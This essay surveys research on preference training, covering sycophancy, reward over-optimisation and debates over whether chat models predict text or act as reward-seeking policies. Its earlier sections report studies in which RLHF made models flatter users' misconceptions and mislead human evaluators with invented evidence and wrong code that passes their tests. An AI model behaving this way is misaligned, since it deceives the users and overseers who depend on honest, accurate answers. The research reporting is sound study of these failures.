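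Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes came from persuasion rather than flattery. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

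Preference labels are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, and some forms of it increased during reinforcement learning. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, trained models using eight combinations of base model, feedback dataset and training method. The base model and its pretraining data seemed to affect the balance between informing and pleasing more than the feedback dataset or training method did.

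Preference data may favour agreement because users are right, and agreeing with them then isn't sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. Ties were the most common result in both datasets, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate, which weakens the claim that labellers generally reward flattery. But when Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points. The researchers didn't train models on these labels, so they couldn't show how much sycophancy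 the gaps would cause.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with RLHF and measured the effect on human evaluators. In one task, a model with 7 billion weights answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In another, a coding model of the same size wrote programs for algorithm problems. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

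The researchers used three training rewards. The first came from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the second from Chatbot Arena votes. For the third, they had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, a check similar to the students' own. Correctness barely improved with any of the three, but people approved of the outputs more often.

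| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance, even though the people whose judgements it was based on had no time limit. Giving labellers more time may therefore not be enough. After training, the question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. The coding model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness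 doesn't explain the extra errors.

In a comparison run, Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct outputs. Correctness improved, and acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than in the main runs. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the larger rise in the main runs. The result is clearest for programs, where evaluators' confidence also became a better guide to whether their judgments were right. For questions, the reward ignored the quality of the argument, and the arguments became so unconvincing that people often answered "unsure", so part of the improvement there may come from worse explanations rather than more honest ones. The experiments used small models and people without AI assistance, so the error rates may not apply to current assistants.

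### AI judges have errors of their own

An AI judge can check far more answers than a person can, but it has biases, such as GPT-4's preference for longer summaries. Some biases come from the judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

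They then trained a model with 3 billion weights on 20 such rubrics, and on 20 opposite rubrics that played each value down. The training method, GRPO, scores several answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average scores more probable. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test prompts, against 36.9% for the models trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 and was still growing. It was in the same direction for all 20 values.

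The effect is small, and the researchers deliberately chose values likely to favour sycophancy. When they chose 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

AI judges can also be accurate. The grader in the same study agreed with the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 examples. Its task was easier than a typical labeller's because it determined whether the user's claim was valid before assessing the response. An AI judge that only picks the better answer can miss a false claim, just as a hurried person can.

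### Pushing the reward too far

A reward model can also differ from the people who labelled its data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the consequences using a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people, and treated its preferences as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, then trained a language model to score highly on the smaller models. The result was what researchers call over-optimisation, in which the smaller reward model's score kept rising during training while the large model's score rose and then fell.

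If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward after reinforcement learning followed the curve

true reward = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With a at 1 and b at 0.4, for example, the true reward peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is about 20. It is back to zero, its starting value, at about 148. Selecting the best of n answers by their scores, without changing any weights, gave a similar curve, d × (a − b × d). Gao and colleagues fitted that formula with n up to 1,000 and correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

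Two effects may explain why the true reward rises more slowly than the reward model's score and then falls. First, scores contain noise, so choosing high-scoring answers partly means choosing answers that were overrated by chance. If noise accounts for half of the variation in scores, only about half of an increase in score is real. This slows progress but normally wouldn't make the true reward fall. Second, some answers are unlike those in the training data, which probably causes the fall. If the longer answer was better in every training pair, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps.

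Larger reward models and more labels reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the number of labels, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, so developers can't use their curves to work out how many to collect. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the true reward at any given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

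Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Correcting for answer length changed the results but didn't prevent the decline in quality.

### Fresh labels help, up to a point

One remedy is to repeat the cycle with new labels on the improved model's answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that if a and b stay the same and the total distance d is split evenly into k rounds, the true reward should increase by b × d × log k. In the example above, two rounds would raise the reward from 1.79 to 3.04 at the distance where it previously peaked, and four rounds would raise it to 4.28. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

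*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF on a language model with 410 million weights. In each round, the latest model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a much larger reward model again took the place of people. After one round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence, because the new reward models had learned from the kinds of answers the language model now produced. Gains levelled off after three rounds for most versions of the method, and some over-optimisation remained in all of them.

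The best version pooled the labels from every round and restarted the language model from its supervised fine-tuned weights each round. When training continued from the previous round's weights, a model that had badly over-optimised did not recover, even with a new reward model. Gao and colleagues' calculation assumes that each round continues from the last, but it also assumes short rounds. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps per round, which gave the model more time to over-optimise before new labels arrived. Online loops also keep updating the same weights, so they may depend on small updates and on catching problems early.

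In both experiments, the labels are correct by definition. The results show that fresh labels help a reward model match its labellers, but not that fresh labels correct the labellers' mistakes. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. If people approve of a wrong program because it passes their tests, asking them about similar programs will produce more mistaken approvals.

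### Better labels, more signals and written principles

Defenders of preference training reply that developers can improve the labels, combine several reward signals and give judges written principles, and some evidence supports each of these. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined Community Alignment, a dataset built to study diverse values with annotators from five countries. Its preferred answers were only 1.5 points more agreeable overall, and they were 2.3 points less agreeable when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. So it seems to matter who labels the data and how, although the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers.

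HH-RLHF shows why developers might want separate signals for helpfulness and harmlessness. Labellers judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and a reward model fitted to both sets isn't told which standard applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. A reward model fitted to both sets scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts, against 4% for one fitted only to harmlessness labels. But on ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at scoring the more helpful answer higher.

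Their alternative predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so answers on which the two standards conflict get a wide range. Ranking answers by the bottom of the range reduced the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The method doesn't need a record of which standard each labeller used. Adding more reward models is less promising. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the reward models from all rounds was not much better than using the latest one, though it helped more when they were larger.

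Written principles can reduce sycophancy as well as cause it. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before the text that Claude 2's reward model scored, the reward model chose less sycophantic answers. The improvement was modest compared with what a perfect judge, which always chose a truthful answer when there was one, could achieve. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers chosen by the reward model without the request were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the perfect judge.

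None of these remedies settles how to choose between people who want different things. For the bread recipe, a stored note about the user's preferred units would remove the need for a compromise. But personal information can make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before a message from that user. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14, by an average of 7 points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user had little effect.

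## Three views of what a deployed language model is

People who agree on how preference training works can still disagree about what it produces. Some critics regard a chat assistant as a fixed predictor of its training text. Others reply that preference training has made it a policy that selects outputs to obtain reward. A smaller number of researchers and developers treat the developer, the model and its users as a single system that learns.

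### Two claims in one phrase

People who call a model a fixed predictor claim both that its outputs estimate what would come next in its training text and that its weights don't change while people use it, but either claim can be true without the other.

Pretraining makes a model a predictor, in the sense that its probabilities match how common each word is in the training text. Suppose that after "250" in the text's bread recipes, the next word is "grams" 70% of the time and "millilitres" 30% of the time. The pretraining loss, −log p, is lowest on average when the model gives "grams" a probability of exactly 70%. At 99%, the average loss would more than double, from 0.61 to 1.39, because the model would be almost certain of "grams" but wrong 30% of the time. If the developer instead gave the model a point whenever it wrote the word that the text used, it would average 0.58 points by keeping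 to the 70:30 split and 0.70 by always writing "grams". Training on these points would therefore produce a policy, which picks whichever word earns the most points on average.

A model with fixed weights always assigns the same next-token probabilities to the same input. Its answers can still vary because software draws each token at random from those probabilities, and they can improve during a conversation because the input grows. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a deployed model's weights as frozen and interprets in-context learning as a form of pattern completion. If the input contains several English sentences with French translations and ends with another English sentence, the natural continuation is a French translation of that last sentence.

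Every combination of the two properties is possible:

| | Weights fixed in use | Weights updated during use |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | A released base model, such as Llama 3.1 405B | A phone keyboard that keeps training on what its owner types |
| Policy | A chess program that trained by playing itself and then stopped training | Cursor's Tab, across its frequent checkpoints |

People often use evidence against the claim that a deployed model is only a predictor to attack the claim that it isn't learning from users, and vice versa. If a chatbot remembers that a user bakes in grams, that doesn't show it is more than a predictor, since a predictor with the same note in its input would also favour grams. And a model that was trained on human preferences last year isn't necessarily learning from anyone's preferences today.

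### The case for a fixed predictor

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The paper described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely the forms are to combine and without any reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and parrots are popularly thought to repeat words without understanding them. Bender gave students the same definition in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (2024).

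Millière and Buckner attribute the argument behind the definition to a 2020 paper by Bender and Koller. The argument depends on an older distinction in linguistics between form and meaning. Form is the part of language that anyone can observe, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between those marks and what somebody intends to communicate with them. A language model trains on form alone. If meaning can't be learned from form alone, then a language model can't learn it, however much text it trains on and however fluent it becomes. Most of the dispute is about the premise that meaning can't be learned this way. Millière and Buckner discuss one reply, that part of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, which text does record.

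Bender also explains why the output convinces people. In the El País interview *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she said that people who know a language well stop noticing its form and seem to experience the meaning directly. As they read, they automatically infer what the author believes and is trying to say. Models imitate how people use language in many contexts, so readers respond to their text in the same way. If she is right, a reader's strong impression of a mind behind the text is not evidence that there is one.

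The term "stochastic parrot" has a narrower definition than its popular use suggests. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, explained in a 2026 blog post that "parroting" doesn't mean repeating whole passages, since a model assembles small spans of text according to how probable each is given the text before it. She added that the phrase doesn't apply to the larger AI systems built around language models. By that standard, a chat product with search and memory isn't a stochastic parrot, although the model inside it may be.

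In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender pointed out that companies have hired people to write dialogues and possible answers, though critics often accuse her of ignoring what happens after pretraining. On this account, a chat model sounds like a helpful assistant because its developer trained it to imitate helpful conversations. That is a fair description of supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss as pretraining. It fits reinforcement learning less well, because there the model trains on its own answers, and a high score can make an answer more probable even if no person ever wrote anything like it.

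Much of Bender's criticism is aimed at people. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object to words such as "thinks" and "hallucinates" because they present a product as an agent and hide the responsibility of those who build and use it. They borrow a test from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers naming part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and then seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. If the same test is applied to "learns from feedback", the claim becomes that a company recorded what users did, chose which of those records to count, and ran a program that changed some numbers. Bender's 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, was also about how people research, develop and sell AI. Measurements showing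 that chat models no longer predict their training text would therefore count against the 2021 definition but not against this criticism.

Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, defend the metaphor on similar grounds. They reject both the use of "parrot" as a quick dismissal and the idea that better models make the criticism outdated. Their concern is what kind of process is involved and who bears its burdens, not whether the models work.

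Other people have attached further claims to the phrase, and these call for very different evidence.

| What "stochastic parrot" can mean | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model strings tokens together from counts of what followed what | Internal structure that a table of counts lacks |
| Its answers may be right, but the process behind them isn't reasoning | Evidence about the process, given an agreed definition of reasoning |
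| Its skills are surface patterns that will fail on unfamiliar problems | Success on unfamiliar problems |
| It can't revise its beliefs when it meets new evidence | Lasting changes in response to evidence |
| It has no goals of its own | Behaviour that pursues the same end across different situations |
| It can't answer for what it asserts, so it takes no part in giving reasons | A change in how society treats it |
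| It lacks consciousness or a soul | Possibly nothing it could do |

The claim about counts is the easiest to reject. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10²⁵ possible five-token sequences, while a pretraining set of 50 trillion tokens has only 5 × 10¹³, so a table of what followed each sequence would be almost entirely empty. Most of those sequences are nonsense, but a prompt of several sentences is usually absent from the training data too, and models still continue it sensibly. Refuting this claim does not refute the claim about answering for assertions, and a critic who loses the argument about counts can switch to another claim without noticing.

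Only the claim about revising beliefs concerns fixed weights. When the 2021 paper appeared, GPT-3 could already use new information in its input, so the claim is defensible only if "revise" means making a change that lasts beyond the conversation.

The strongest case that fixed weights are a serious fault comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models are a dead end because they don't learn from the consequences of their actions. A baker who adds too much water sees the dough slump and uses less next time. During pretraining, a model predicts text that already exists, so a wrong guess has no effect on what follows. After deployment, the model's bad advice may well ruin a loaf, but that result doesn't change its weights.

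Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* gives a further reason, which Sutton and Javed, his former student, call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that fits the part of the world it has met and needs continual updating as it meets other parts. If so, a larger training set would delay the problem without removing it. Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting, one of the main reasons developers freeze weights, "totally curable" with their methods. His company depends on that claim, and it conflicts with reports that forgetting is no less severe in large models.

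Sutton's description is least accurate for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. When a model's program fails its tests, the failure is a consequence of the model's action, and it changes the weights. Sutton can answer that the developer chose the tests in advance and that the learning stops at release. After the interview, Patel summarised Sutton's position as saying that language models can't learn on the job, and that an architecture that could would not need a separate training phase. On this reading, the argument is mainly about fixed weights and would apply to a fixed policy as much as to a fixed predictor.

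In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel replied that imitation can still be a foundation for learning from experience. He compared human text to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but were not a dead end for civilisation. He also called imitation learning "just short horizon RL", with episodes one token long. The comparison is useful, but rewarding each correctly guessed token teaches a model to write "grams" every time, whereas the pretraining loss teaches it to write "grams" 70% of the time. Patel still expects that if language models lead to general intelligence, the systems they then build will follow Sutton's approach.

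Bender and Sutton support the same view for nearly opposite reasons. Sutton wants machines that learn as animals do and believes people can build them. He credits language models with about a quarter of intelligence. Bender objects to describing such machines as minds at all. A model that updated its weights every minute might meet much of Sutton's demand without addressing Bender's objection.

### The case for a policy

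The journalist Kelsey Piper accepts that the parrot label was once apt. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), she explains that one stage of training produces a model that predicts the next piece of text. She has used such models and considers them nothing like today's. She writes that the label dates from a time when fine-tuning them for particular tasks was still new. The timing supports her account of the label's origin, since the paper that introduced it appeared in 2021 and InstructGPT followed in 2022.

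Llama's and Tülu's answers about the president in 2006 show this difference. *Seven Perspectives on LLMs* gives a similar example, in which a base model turned a question about a capital city into a quiz. This contrast is weaker evidence that a deployed model is a policy than it looks, because supervised fine-tuning can produce most of it, and a model that has had only supervised fine-tuning is still a predictor, though of a different collection of text.

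The better argument is that RLHF changes the training objective. Millière and Buckner point out that next-token prediction contains no preference for truthful, useful or inoffensive language. RLHF adds such a standard, so that outputs are "not just statistically likely, but also preferred from a human perspective". In the recipe example, the reference model gave the answer in grams a probability of 10%, and the RLHF optimum with β at 0.5 gave it 66%. The second figure depends on how much labellers liked the answer and on a penalty that the developer chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often anything occurs in the training text.

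In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander defends the models differently, by distinguishing a training task from what it produces. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, and according to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns within a lifetime by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections when it is wrong. But people doing arithmetic follow steps such as carrying the one, without thinking about reproduction or feeling that they are predicting anything. Alexander argues that next-token prediction shaped language models in the same way, and that the process inside them need not resemble guessing the next word from word counts.

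His main example is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which requires it to track how many characters it has used. The researchers found that the model represents this count as a position along a helix-like curve in six dimensions. A separate dimension for each count would take about a hundred dimensions, and a single dimension would be too coarse. The model compares the count with the length of the line by an operation like rotating one curve against another.

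Predicting a line break is itself a next-token task, so the example is good evidence against the idea that the model looks up word frequencies, but no evidence that the model does anything other than predict. The essay's overall argument has the same limit, because it would apply equally to a base model that had never had preference training, whose outputs are predictions by anyone's definition. *Against LLM reductionism* argues more cautiously that training on next-token prediction leaves open how a model works and what abilities it can acquire. The comparison with the brain also fails in one important respect, because a brain keeps adjusting its connections after every surprise and a released model doesn't. Alexander's argument therefore doesn't answer Sutton.

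Alexander is attacking an inference that Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy, which is to argue that a system can't have some ability because its workings can be described in humbler terms. A piano is a set of hammers striking strings, but it still produces harmony. The humbler description rules out an ability only if someone shows that a system of that kind can't have it. Millière and Buckner suggest starting from the most sceptical hypothesis, that the machine retrieves stored replies, and looking for evidence that would refute it. The word "policy" should be treated with the same care. Calling a model a policy describes what its training rewarded, and doesn't show that it understands anything or wants the reward.

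Alexander reports that readers of Piper's article defended the fixed-predictor view by objecting that fine-tuning and RLHF are only extra layers on a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction. Taken literally, this is wrong, because preference training normally changes the weights that pretraining set. The objection is stronger as a claim about proportions, since pretraining takes trillions of tokens and preference datasets are tiny by comparison. The mathematics of RLHF also supports the objection. At the optimum, the probability of an answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor for the reward, so the predictor remains part of the formula, and an answer it would never give still has zero probability.

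How much of the predictor is left depends on β and on the size of the rewards. The amount of preference data isn't a good guide, since a reward model trained on a small dataset can change the output a great deal. Researchers can instead test whether the layer is thin by comparing how well models predict text before and after preference training.

### The case for the whole arrangement

Both of these views are about a single set of weights. But the assistant people use this year differs from last year's, and this may be partly because of how people used last year's. A common definition of learning in computer science is improvement at a task with experience. By that definition, the developer, the model and the users might learn together, even if no released model learns anything.

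*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) is mainly about a mismatch within RLHF. Developers fit the reward model to one measure, train the language model on another and evaluate the result on a third, and success on one doesn't guarantee success on the next. The paper also describes how data from users can enter training. RLHF already contains a feedback loop between the language model and the reward model. If the developer releases the model, collects data from its users and retrains the reward model on that data, this adds a second loop around the first. The second loop gives the developer a chance to correct faults that the reward model missed, such as a habit of evasive or long-winded answers, but it also makes the process harder to engineer.

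In symbols, let θₜ be the weights of release t, and let Dₜ be the record of what people asked that release and how they reacted:

- Dₜ depends on θₜ, because people react to the answers they get
- θₜ₊₁ depends on θₜ, on Dₜ and on the developer's choices

Each θₜ is a fixed set of numbers, but θ changes over the sequence, and those changes carry information from users. Millière and Buckner call deployed weights frozen, and they also write that developers can repeat RLHF so that the model improves with each iteration. These statements are consistent because the first is about a single θ and the second is about the sequence.

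This view is mostly implicit in how developers work, and few people defend it as an account of what a language model is. OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT partly on prompts from people who had tried earlier versions, and Cursor's engineers use programmers' reactions to update their model's weights within hours. Cursor's system is the clearest case, because a program converts each reaction into a reward and no engineer has to interpret it.

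An obvious objection is that this view counts too much as learning. Car makers also change their designs after complaints, and nobody concludes that the car has learned. The reply has to be that it matters how feedback leads to changes. When an engineer reads complaints and redesigns the brakes, the engineer has learned. When a program adjusts billions of weights from billions of recorded reactions, there may be nobody who knows what the new weights contain, so it is more natural to say that the arrangement itself has learned. OpenAI's practice lies somewhere between these cases, since its staff choose the reward signals and decide which candidate to release, while a program calculates the changes to the weights.

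It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from users. New releases have better pretraining data, more computing power and more training with verifiable rewards, so they would probably be better than the old ones even without user feedback. To measure the users' contribution, a developer would have to compare versions of the same release trained with and without user data. Not every update helps, either. OpenAI had to withdraw the GPT-4o update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward.

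The view partly answers Sutton, because consequences do eventually reach the weights. But his ideal agent learns from its own experience as it goes, whereas a release averages many people's reactions and arrives after their conversations are over. The view also fits well with Bender and Inie's concern about accountability. If the learner includes the developer, then the description includes the people who choose what to collect and reward, and nobody can treat the model's behaviour as something that simply happened.

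### Where the views are compatible

The whole-arrangement view is compatible with either of the others. A developer could keep retraining a base model on newer text, including its users' conversations. Each release would then be a fixed predictor, and successive releases would improve. Each release could also be a fixed policy, as with most chat assistants, or one of the rapidly changing policies in Cursor's products. The policy view is also compatible with the claim that weights stay fixed in use, and Millière and Buckner accept both.

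Only the "predictor" and "policy" views conflict directly. A model's probabilities cannot be purely estimates of its training text if they also depend on how much labellers liked each answer. Even this conflict can be a matter of degree, because the RLHF objective combines a reward with a penalty for departing from the predictor. A person could reasonably hold that today's assistants are policies that began as predictors, that their weights are fixed during a conversation, and that the companies running them learn from users.

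The three views still lead to different expectations on five questions:

1. Does a preference-trained model still predict text? The fixed-predictor view needs the answer to be yes, at least for the most part. The policy view needs preference training to have changed what the probabilities mean. The whole-arrangement view can accept either result.
2. Do a model's weights change after release? Sutton's criticism depends on their staying fixed. For the policy view the answer makes no difference. The whole-arrangement view needs new weights to arrive regularly, and it becomes more persuasive as the interval gets shorter.
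3. How much can users' reactions teach a model? If weights are fixed, the answer is nothing that outlasts the input and any stored notes, until somebody retrains the model. If a model is a policy, reactions can teach it whatever a reward can capture. The whole-arrangement view is interesting only if that turns out to be a substantial amount.
4. What happens when a model shapes the reactions it is trained on? A pure predictor may mislead people, but its training gives it no reason to steer them. Training a policy on approval can favour any answer that wins approval, and in a repeated loop the effect can build up from one update to the next.
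5. Which criticisms need the training dataset to be fixed? Complaints about outdated knowledge, or about values frozen at the time of training, seem to lose force if new data keep arriving. Bender's argument from form and meaning doesn't, if the new data are only more text. It is less clear what happens to it when the new data are people's reactions, since a reaction is a judgement about an answer and may reflect whether the bread rose.

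## Whether a preference-trained model still predicts text

RLHF's optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue from this, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, that RLHF conditions a predictor on a piece of evidence rather than replacing it. This is the best argument that a preference-trained model still predicts text, but measurements of trained models only partly support it.

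### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian update starts with a prior probability for each possibility. It multiplies each prior by a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood, which makes the RLHF optimum the posterior.

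In the recipe example with β at 1, the likelihoods are in the ratio 1 to 2.72 to 7.39. To turn them into probabilities, suppose a reader approves 14% of answers in cups, 37% of answers with both units and every answer in grams. The reference model writes 1,000 answers, and the reader throws out the ones she doesn't approve.

| Answer | Prior | Written | Approved | Share of approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
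| Cups only | 0.6 | 600 | 81 | 0.28 |
| Cups and grams | 0.3 | 300 | 110 | 0.38 |
| Grams only | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 0.34 |

The last column is the RLHF optimum. Someone who knew only that the reader had approved an answer should use these probabilities to guess which answer it was. In that sense the optimum is still a prediction, but only about approved answers. The filter produces the same probabilities without changing the model's weights. Korbak and colleagues regard filtering and RLHF as two ways of approximating the same target. Filtering discards unwanted answers after the model writes them, while RLHF trains a model to write the remaining ones directly.

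Korbak and colleagues also argue that reward maximisation doesn't explain why RLHF works. Without the penalty, the best possible policy writes only its highest-scoring answers, even if the reward measures people's preferences perfectly. Researchers had already seen models lose fluency and variety in this way on tasks from translation to code generation. Generative distributional control moves a model towards a target distribution without reinforcement learning, and gets comparable results. They conclude that RLHF works because it matches the model to a target distribution.

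People disagree about how much one can infer about a real model from the equivalence, but nobody seriously disputes the mathematics. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence again for sequences of states and describes it as a known result.

### What the argument leaves out

The likelihood is the weakest part of the analogy because, unlike an ordinary likelihood, it depends on β, which the developer chooses, as well as on facts about the world. Halving β squares every likelihood, as if a second reader had independently approved the same answer. With β at 0.1, the optimum is what a Bayesian would believe after ten independent approvals, even though the labels haven't changed. This optimum gives the answer in grams a probability of 99.99%. If the reference model had written that answer only once in a thousand times, the probability would still be almost 99%.

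Approval is also poor evidence about any existing text. If a predictor learns that a recipe's author is Danish, it should raise the probability that quantities are in grams, and this new probability can be checked against other recipes by Danish authors. The RLHF optimum can't be checked this way unless somebody creates a matching collection of text by filtering the reference model's answers with the same reward.

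*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that under common settings, including a weak KL penalty, the optimal model tends to concentrate its probability on a few answers. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time may therefore have been optimized correctly. The optimal model still preserves part of the prior, since two answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds at any β. For example, if two correct proofs earn the same reward and the reference model writes one nine times as often as the other, so does the optimal model.

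*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty less favourably than Korbak and colleagues do. It argues that maximising the average reward pushes a model towards a few outputs and that the penalty only counteracts this pressure, so developers have to tune it carefully. Both accounts fit the same equation, but Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account is more informative when β is large and the prior still matters.

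The trained model can also differ from the optimum. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target from approximating it, and their proof concerns the target. They acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why, in Anthropic's experiments, reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading but notes that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training at the same KL divergence. A developer who stops early gets a model partway to a posterior, and the proof doesn't establish how far it has got. DPO can also miss the target by moving probability to answers that nobody compared.

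Even at the exact optimum, a next-token probability depends on the rewards of the answers that could follow, as well as on what usually comes next. Suppose the answers in cups and in both units begin with "2", and the answer in grams begins with "250". The reference model gives these openings 90% and 10%, while the optimum with β at 1 gives them 66% and 34%, although nobody has judged the openings themselves. The optimum multiplies each token's reference probability by the average of exp(r/β) over the answers that could follow. A chess program similarly values a move by the positions it could lead to. But a predictor given that a story ends happily will also adjust its next-word probabilities, so this dependence on later text doesn't favor either description.

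### How well the models predict ordinary text

A posterior should predict unfiltered text worse than its prior does. If recipes follow the reference model's probabilities, that model's average loss on them is 0.90, while the optimal policy's is 1.17 when β is 1 and 2.01 when β is 0.5. A rise in loss after RLHF is therefore compatible with the Bayesian reading, but it is evidence against the simpler claim that a chat model still predicts its pretraining text.

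Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured this rise in *Predicting vs. Acting*. They compared two base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with chat models made from them (Llama 2 Chat, Tulu 2 and an RLHF version of OLMo). The test text came from nine collections, including Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers, BBC news published after the models' release, and conversations with assistants. The chat models predicted the text in every collection worse than the base models did, even the conversations. The conversation result is harder to reconcile with a literal reading of RLHF as conditioning on good assistant answers, although labellers wouldn't have approved everything in those conversations.

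A model could do badly on this measure because it is too confident, even if it ranks the possible next words correctly. Li and colleagues tested for this by having Llama 2 guess the last word of narrative passages and scoring only the order of its guesses. At 7 billion weights, the base model's first guess was right 68.4% of the time and the chat model's 56.7%. At 70 billion, the figures were close, at 67.6% and 66.5%. But the larger chat model averaged 8.6 wrong guesses before reaching the right word, against 6.2 for the base model, so when its first guess was wrong, it could be far off. Rescaling the probabilities would not fix this, because it would leave the order of the guesses unchanged.

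Li and colleagues also tried to restore the lost ability by training the models further on text from each collection. The chat models still did worse than the base models, but the base models had received the same extra training, so the chat models may have regained their original level without catching up. Li and colleagues claim only that recovery isn't trivial.

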